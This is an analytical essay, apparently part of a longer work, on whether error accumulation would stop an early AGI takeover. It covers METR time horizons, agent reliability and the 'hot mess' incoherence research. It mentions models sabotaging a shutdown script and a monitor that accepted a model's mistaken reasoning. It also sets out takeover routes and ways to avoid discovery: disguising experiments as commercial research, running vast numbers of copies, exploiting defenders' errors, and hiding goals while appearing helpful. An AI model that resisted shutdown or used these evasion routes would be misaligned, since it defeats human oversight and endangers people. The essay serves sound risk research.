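titotal's fifth premise, that a takeover tolerates few errors, usually rests on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that every step has to work, and that the AI gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a plan of 100 steps

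0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time. It completes a plan of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, or once in some 23,000 attempts.

The same arithmetic seems to prove that nobody can build an airport. Large projects take far more than 1,000 steps and people make errors throughout, but they notice most of the errors and put them right. Suppose that the AI catches nine in ten of its errors and fixes them before they do lasting damage. Only one step in 1,000 then goes wrong for good, and the chances of success rise to 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. In general, if e is the share of steps that go wrong and r is the share of those errors that the AI repairs, the plan succeeds with probability

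(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repairing 90% of errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. titotal could therefore be right that an early AGI will make many errors but wrong that they will make its plan fail. The dispute is as much about recovery as about error rates, and recovery depends on whether the AI notices an error while it can still undo the damage. A faulty program may take only a minute to rewrite, but once an army has discovered the plot, the AI can't reverse that.

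The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of holding a false belief that ruins every step, and no other flaws. On average it gets 99% of steps right, like the system above, but it completes the 1,000-step plan 99% of the time. We can predict little about a long plan from an average error rate unless we also know how the errors cluster.

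### METR's time horizons

Nobody has measured these quantities for a takeover. The closest thing to a measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and tracks how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known metric, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It is not how long an AI can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

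To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the time humans took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

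Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's newest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth was slower in earlier years, though the rate depends on the period and the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

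The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Few of the tasks were hard enough to distinguish the best models. METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

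The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can make it much harder for an AI or barely harder at all. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in time horizons, but the leading models passed that range long ago.

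### Ord's constant-hazard model

A plan that can bear only one failure in a hundred needs a 99% horizon, and METR publishes none. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

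S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

A task of length h succeeds half the time, one of length 2h a quarter of the time, and one of length 3h an eighth of the time. This is the product rule again, with minutes in place of steps. Turned round, the formula gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability p:

t = h × log₂(1/p).

If an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task, and it completes tasks of 27 hours (more than three working days) half the time, it would complete tasks of about 8.7 hours 80% of the time and tasks of only 23 minutes 99% of the time.

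The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The table uses METR's original estimates for three AI models from 2025, as reported in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
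| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5 but almost the same 80% horizon, so it was better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The next jump, to Claude Mythos Preview, did not follow this pattern. Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for that model from METR's chart. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the longest tasks it completed at roughly 16 hours, the limit of what METR could then measure. If 16 hours was its 50% horizon, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours, which is close to Naam's reading. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds over the long run, and the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is weak evidence against that.

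On longer tasks, the formula instead predicts too low a success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Using the middle of each range, Ord's formula predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%. Part of the difference may arise because researchers are selective about which long tasks they give the agents. But a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because agents fail some short tasks however often they try and complete some long ones easily.

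METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of curve makes little difference within the range METR has tested, but a very large one for a long plan. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon attempting a 1,000-hour task, about six months of one person's work, Ord's formula gives a one in 140 billion chance of success. METR's type of curve flattens out much more and gives about 11%, using the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two measured horizons. Neither number is a forecast, since nobody has tested agents on tasks of that length. However, a sceptic who quotes the lower figure is relying on a formula that already predicts too steep a fall in success between three and six hours.

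Even if Ord is right, the protection that errors provide against a takeover can disappear quickly. In his model, each time an AI's time horizon doubles, a plan's chance of success rises to its square root. A 1% chance becomes 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rise from 1% to 75% takes about 14 months.

### Retries, copies and messier work

Ord's formula treats a task as a single attempt by a single agent. Retries and parallel copies help a good deal when the failures are a matter of luck, but not when the agent lacks the skill. Suppose that a plan has ten steps like the tasks on which METR tested GPT-5, and that the agent may retry each as often as it likes. If a third of such steps are simply beyond it, the chance that none of the ten is beyond it is

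(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

Even unlimited retries won't get an agent through a step it can't do. The agent has to find a way around that step, and it may well find one if it has many possible routes.

The length of the whole plan also matters less than it seems to. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them up and solve them separately. A takeover might take millions of hours of work and still consist mostly of pieces that an AI can do and check one at a time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could be good enough for all of those pieces. The argument from accumulating errors then depends on the parts that are hard to divide, such as keeping one deception consistent for months or judging from scattered hints whether anyone has become suspicious.

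These parts of a takeover also differ from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. In a takeover, no program could score the work, the AI would face opponents and have limited money and computing power, and some mistakes would end the attempt.

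Agents do much worse when the work is messier. Using data from inside the companies, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. He calculates that benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 times longer at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

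Some of this gap comes from which people the agents are compared with. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code. Naam accepts that this difference could account for up to a factor of ten. The rest of the gap suggests that an agent's benchmark horizon overstates the length of task it can complete outside a test setting.

Two other results from November 2026 agree with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring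 philosophical arguments. Nobody can automatically check work on these tasks or a conspirator's most important judgements.

### Whether agents notice their own failures

The repair rate in the formula depends on noticing errors, which time horizons don't measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Princeton University, comes closer to measuring it. It argues that an average success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power want to know about a system. For example, two agents can both succeed 90% of the time, while one fails only on a known kind of task and the other fails at random.

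They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. Twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

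| Aspect | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether results, actions and costs stayed the same |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | How much of its success the agent kept |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether its confidence matched its results |
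| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly |

Safety stays out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Success rates rose a great deal over those two years, and reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an update that added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers had meanwhile blocked several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers, and corrected their measure of consistent results. For a task with success rate p, that measure is now

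(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. A weak model can therefore score well by failing consistently. Newer agents may fail less often than old ones even though reliability has risen slowly, but a success on one run is still a poor guarantee of success on the next. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to large models having more ways to approach a task.

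The results on repair are mixed. Most agents coped almost perfectly when the researchers made tools fail, because a failed tool usually returns an error message and the agent can try again. They were much worse at recognising failures that produced no message. The study distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to tell successes from failures. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence closely matches its success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the work it should redo.

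Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker's ranking completed 80% of its tasks but had a discrimination score of 0.54. Given one of its successes and one of its failures, it was more confident in the success only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agent with the best discrimination scored 0.75.

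An agent with a score of 0.54 that went back over its least certain work would redo good work almost as often as bad. This supports titotal's argument more than the raw error rates do, because the worst errors in a takeover would probably give the agent no sign that anything was wrong. For example, a mistake could lead investigators to open a file on the agent without its knowledge.

Still, asking an agent for its confidence is a crude way to find errors. A second copy could review the work, or the agent could write tests for it. The researchers also tried only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and two benchmarks can't represent the whole range of work. Stronger models have appeared since. Predictability scores rose when the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with faulty answer keys, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from those keys.

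A rogue AI would also have to work without the human corrections that today's agents often need, because it couldn't ask its supervisors to check its takeover plan without revealing it.

### How much error different routes tolerate

The product rule fits best where an AI designs a decisive technology and uses it immediately, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of microscopic machines that strike everyone at once. Such a plan may have few visible steps, but a design error stays hidden until the machines fail.

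titotal's objection is that nobody can compute some of these steps in advance, any more than physicists can solve the equations for a large molecule exactly, so a designer has to build things and see what happens. Experiments need laboratories, materials and usually people, any of which may give the project away.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that the design has ten stages, and that the AI has a 20% chance of getting each one right without an experiment. It gets all ten right with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now let it experiment until each stage works, which takes five tries per stage on average and 50 in all. If each try carries a 2% chance that someone notices and stops the project, the AI gets through undiscovered with probability

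0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

The experiments have replaced almost certain failure with a substantial risk of discovery. If each experiment has a 0.1% chance of being discovered, perhaps because the work looks like ordinary commercial research, the chance of staying hidden rises to 95%. In this example, therefore, the designer's cleverness matters less than how suspicious the experiments look.

Experiments also take time. Fifty week-long experiments, each depending on the one before, would take almost a year, which is too long for a fast takeover. Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently powerful mind learns more from each experiment and so needs fewer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as expecting AI systems to "very quickly develop novel weapons" if they first go through a feedback loop of improving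 AI research. Both claims concern systems well beyond the first AGI, which would need many experiments or a good deal of luck.

An AI that slowly gathers money and influence can afford to be wrong far more often. Suppose that it makes a long series of equal bets at even odds and wins 55% of them. If it can afford to lose only one stake, it will go broke sooner or later with probability 82%, because the chance of eventual ruin with k stakes in reserve is

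(0.45/0.55)ᵏ.

With 20 stakes in reserve, the chance of ruin is under 2%, even though the AI loses 45% of its bets. Reserves, like repair in the earlier formula, make individual failures less likely to end the plan. Cortés's native allies were a similar reserve, and they let him survive the loss of the capital.

Money can't make up for every error, though. If investigators discover what the AI is planning, it may lose everything at once, however rich it is. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year, the AI has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The plan may also end in an open seizure of power, which the AI can't rehearse. The plan isn't fast either, although an AI that companies and governments have already put in charge of important systems could skip much of the work of accumulating resources.

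Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, described another route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), arguing that AI systems could defeat people without being cleverer than them. He argued that training the first human-level AI would take so much computing power that its owner could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, people would face something like a rival population whose members don't sleep and share the same aims.

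When a task needs only one success, having many copies makes individual errors matter less. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a network, at least one almost certainly will. More copies don't help with blind spots they all share, however, and they make secrecy harder, because one slip is enough to expose the plot. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plot, it stays secret only 37% of the time. People would also notice hundreds of millions of copies running on hardware that somebody pays for, unless the copies were officially doing something else. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies depend on secrecy or people's trust until they control machines that people can't switch off, after which they could survive exposure.

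Premise 5 is strongest against a takeover that has to be fast. Designing a decisive technology could be quick, but only for an AI that needs few experiments. Accumulating wealth leaves room for mistakes but takes years. Running vast numbers of copies could be quick and still leave room for mistakes, provided that the AI already has the hardware or people leave it in charge of theirs. titotal's premise therefore needs a second assumption, that people won't have given an early AGI this kind of access. That is a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and companies already run large numbers of agents at once.

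### The defenders' errors

All of this arithmetic has counted only the AI's mistakes, but an exposed mistake stops a plan only if somebody notices it and responds. Some errors need no help from an opponent, since a machine that doesn't work fails whether or not anyone is watching. For the others, the formula needs one more factor. If d is the chance that people notice an unrepaired error and act on it in time, the plan succeeds with probability

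(1 − e(1 − r)d)ⁿ.

An AI that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan if people catch every remaining error. Its chance rises to 61% if they catch only half of those errors, and to 90% if they catch only a tenth. Careless defenders can help the AI as much as a large improvement in its competence would.

Defenders make mistakes. Anthropic's models reached real companies because somebody had misconfigured a network, and an automated monitor accepted a model's mistaken reasoning that the setting was simulated. Security researchers and software companies published more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how many openings defenders leave.

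The count of recorded vulnerabilities partly reflects how diligently people search for them, and people can start to fix the ones they find. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities, and breaking into a computer doesn't give an attacker anything close to control of a country. Even so, an attacker can choose the weakest of the many targets that defenders have to protect. An AI with a 1% chance of breaking into each of 200 independent targets would get into at least one of them 87% of the time, if its failed attempts didn't raise the alarm first.

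Defenders can recover from errors too, and they can absorb more losses before they are beaten. They can restore a hacked system from a backup, replace a bribed official, or disconnect a data centre, usually without needing to hide while doing so. A rogue AI also has to run on somebody's computers, and their software has much the same flaws as everyone else's, so a vulnerability that lets the AI into a bank might also let investigators into the machines it runs on.

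## Whether capable systems fail at random or in pursuit of a goal

The arithmetic of long plans assumes that the AI wants the same thing at every step. But an AI could also fail because it doesn't stick to any goal. It might hide money for a takeover on Monday and report the hidden account to its developers on Tuesday. If advanced AI behaves like this, a long hostile plan could fail even if no one tried to stop it.

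### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In the usual takeover story, he argued, an AI pursues one well-defined goal, such as making paperclips, far more consistently than any person or institution does, and may overthrow governments to achieve it. He doubted that intelligence brings such consistency, since humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet yet keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans. When language models misbehaved, he almost never saw them pursuing a clear goal of their own. Their behaviour was badly thought out, and small changes to the prompt's wording could alter it.

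Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a survey of 14 people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked every entry by intelligence, and six others ranked every entry by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains its behaviour. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. The more intelligent one group judged an entry to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. But the coherence raters disagreed widely with one another, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot.

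Commenters on LessWrong suggested other explanations in response to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. People may call a thing coherent when its behaviour is merely simple. An oak tree seems highly coherent, but it wouldn't pull a lever to get water even if it needed some. The list of organisations may also be skewed, because people mostly think of famous ones. If an organisation can become famous by being either very clever or very well coordinated, the famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

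Another commenter argued that the theory would not be reassuring even if true. People may well be less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. The US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind everyone in the country.

Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent share drops from 80% to 40%, effective capability still grows fivefold. Incoherence therefore protects people only if the coherent share falls at least as fast as total capability rises, and we can't infer either rate from rankings.

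### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on AI models directly. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it captures mistakes that the model makes in the same way every time. Variance captures how much the answers differ from run to run. The formula for error-incoherence is then:

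error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose that an agent has to write code that passes a test, and that each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that passes in 7 runs out of 10 has an average score of 0.7. This is 0.3 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is the average squared distance of the individual runs from 0.7:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

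The two parts add up to 0.30, which is the share of runs that fail. The agent's error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%.

Hägele and colleagues treat bias and variance as signs of different dangers. A model that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction every time, so its error should be mostly bias. If the error is mostly variance, the model's failures would look more like a series of industrial accidents.

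The researchers tested three leading reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and the openly available Qwen3 family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

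### How length and size affect the errors

Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence in every setting. When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, its errors varied more from run to run on the longer ones. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but a markedly larger share of their error came from variance. Deliberately giving a model more room to reason slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about its own disconnection in almost every sample.

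The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

The researchers also trained small models, with at most about 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models saw only correct sequences of steps in training, but in the test each had to take 2,048 steps in a row, building on its own earlier ones. As the models got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to move towards it reliably.

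Averaging E independent answers reduces variance to 1/E of its original value but doesn't change bias. The researchers confirmed this reduction in variance for o4-mini with groups of up to 32 answers. For the agent in the example, averaging ten runs would reduce the variance from 0.21 to 0.021, and error-incoherence from 70% to 19%. An AI can do this while it is planning, but it can't send a general ten different messages and average the results. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about irreversible actions.

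### What the ratio leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model almost never fails, but it counts as extremely incoherent because over 99.9% of its error comes from variance. By the same measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

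The pass-or-fail example shows why. An agent that passes with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) and a total error of 1 − p. Its error-incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p,

which is just its pass rate.

| Pass rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

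So on a single test, an agent becomes more "incoherent" simply by getting better. Over many tests the relation is less consistent, because tests that the agent always fails lower the ratio and tests that it always passes don't affect it.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem in the multiple-choice results. When they ran the original code on invented answers, a model that was right in eight runs out of nine got the maximum error-incoherence score of 1, while a model that gave the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine got 0.125. The score is close to 1 whenever a model's most common answer is correct, even if the model rarely gives a different one. Larger models get more questions right, which alone could make error-incoherence rise with size.

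They then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, including how often two runs of the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, even on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions.

RobertM had already objected that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main comparisons show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. Those two are the survey of opinions and the imitation optimisers, which are tiny models, and both are weak grounds for predicting how an AGI will fail. For real language models, the evidence on size now favours the critics.

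The finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length is more robust. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, which by itself should lower error-incoherence, but it rose. The cause is less clear. One critic suggested that a short argument can make only a few answers look plausible, while a long one can support almost any answer. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The comparison of runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

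Another critic thought the measure merges three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something important it read many steps earlier. It may never look for a fact it could have found by asking one question. Or it may consider everything relevant and still choose badly because its values are slightly wrong. The critic proposed experiments to separate them. Repeating the crucial information just before the decision should correct a memory lapse, and encouraging the agent to ask before it acts should correct a failure to look, but neither would correct its values. The critic expected memory lapses to explain most of the trend with length. If so, the trend offers little protection against a takeover, because a rogue AI could keep notes and reread them before each important step.

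Bias is also a poor sign of a wrong goal. RobertM points out that the small imitation optimisers had high bias because they couldn't reach the target, not because they were aiming at something else. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry. Variation doesn't always show confusion, either. One commenter observed that good players of many games choose their moves partly at random so that opponents can't predict them. An AI that chose at random which computers to attack might be harder to stop for the same reason.

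### The reply and the revised version

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially of superintelligence, and promised a revision. The author added that the researchers had not studied two other kinds of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are consistent with one another.

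Sohl-Dickstein later reported that they had updated the blog post accompanying the paper. He apologised for its sloppy parts but thought RobertM's view of the paper itself was wrong. In the updated post, Hägele and colleagues use the phrase "error incoherence" and say its relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent. They now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original called them simply evidence. They also acknowledge that their method needs questions with a definite right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

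The revised paper also uses the narrower term, but its conclusion has changed less. Hägele and colleagues still expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will be inconsistent and won't correspond to any stable goal. But they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted on the tasks they chose. Where training rewards something else, they worry that bias from the badly chosen reward will come to dominate, because a more capable model gets closer to whatever its training rewarded. The experiments were not designed to produce what pessimists fear most, which is a goal that training instilled by mistake.

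### Tests on newer models

Graham and colleagues also devised a stricter test of coherence and gave it to newer models. They argue that a perfectly coherent model can still vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. As an example of ambiguity, they cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. This looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

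So they wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously better answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the answers into groups that contradicted one another. Each of the 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, gave answers that were all compatible on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

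Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did much worse. They behaved badly, but not like a single agent with a plan. One had been trained to write insecure code, which is known to make models express hostile views on other subjects too. Asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. Another, trained on facts that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to say "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

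This is mildly reassuring about misalignment that comes from narrow, crude training, but an AGI's misalignment might arise in other ways. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two models with a political slant, the models became as consistent as the original model. The test has no long tasks, so it can't be used to check the finding about length. Graham and colleagues also say that a good score does not prove that a model is coherent.

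Several studies have run newer agents repeatedly on longer tasks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gave three models the same 100 tasks three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on only 7, so the tasks it always failed account for 86% to 92% of its failures. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 had mixed results on 21 or 22 tasks each. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 69 software problems in all three runs and had mixed results on 7. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs. All four behaved differently across runs with identical inputs, but on hard questions they often settled confidently on the same wrong answer.

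*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports the hot mess theory better. It examined long tasks that the same agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Successful runs tended to use tools in similar ways, and failed runs gradually drifted from that pattern rather than failing because of a single early mistake. The drift appeared in all 11 families of leading models in the study. But agents always failed some other tasks, usually by taking the same wrong path.

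Newer models evidently fail in both ways, and the balance depends on the task. None of these studies supports a general rule that smarter systems fail more randomly. They also don't show that consistent failures come from a hidden goal, since an agent that always fails a task may be unable to do it.

### What random failure would do to a takeover

Random failures would hinder a long plan if nothing corrected them. How much they protect people depends on whether they come from variation in the AI's skill or in its goal.

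If the AI's skill varies, it can often compensate by trying again or consulting its copies. Suppose each copy picks the better of two plans 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among 11 copies then picks the better plan 92% of the time. A vote can't correct a blind spot all the copies share, like KataGo's, so shared blind spots support titotal's argument more than random slips do.

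The reverse is true of goals. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning against the company. About 50 copies would turn, the other 950 might report them, and the 50 might not want the same thing. If the hostility instead comes from a goal that all the copies share, all 1,000 would conspire against the company.

Testing also catches random hostility more easily than hostility in pursuit of a goal. If an AI misbehaves in 1% of runs, a developer who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that incoherent AI would be obvious at every stage of development, while a subtly misaligned and highly coherent AI might seem cooperative until it turned on people. Testing gives less protection against very rare failures. Behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would probably escape the developer's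 tests and still occur about ten times a day in a product that people run ten million times a day.

RobertM complained that the paper assumes away schemers, AIs that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But while it is pretending to be helpful, its only visible errors may be ordinary slips that make it look a little erratic, and it has no reason to stop pretending on a multiple-choice test. Low measured bias is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

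The measure also compares separate runs, whereas a takeover might consist of one very long run. An AI could adopt a different goal each time it starts and then pursue that goal steadily for weeks. It would score as highly incoherent, but any one of those runs could still be dangerous. A commenter who partly defended the paper thought that an AI whose goal changes so easily would probably lose it again as soon as it lost track of what it had been doing, and would then act aimlessly. That seems plausible for an agent with a poor memory, but less so for one that writes its goal down.

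Some agents can already keep to a goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent models kept to this goal well even when pressured to drift from it. The paper notes that agents' inability to pursue goals steadfastly over long periods currently reduces the risk of deception and manipulation. That protection would disappear if agents overcame this weakness. However, the researchers assigned the goal in this experiment, and developers want agents to keep to assigned goals.

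A commenter under RobertM's post argued that even a very incoherent superintelligence would displace humanity. In the commenter's analogy, a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but an emerging civilisation of orcas would be much better off living next to the worm than next to humans. The commenter argued that human wishes would soon stop mattering if an AI were more capable than people and had some opinions about how things should be. The commenter thought it at least 80% likely that creating AGI any time soon would leave humanity without even a minimal future.

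The comparison is persuasive for a system as far above people in ability as people are above ants. An AGI about as capable as a human lacks that advantage, so well-organised opponents could beat it if it abandons half its projects and its copies work against one another. The hot mess theory therefore supports titotal's argument, which concerns early systems, more than it supports the hope that incoherence will make superintelligence safe.

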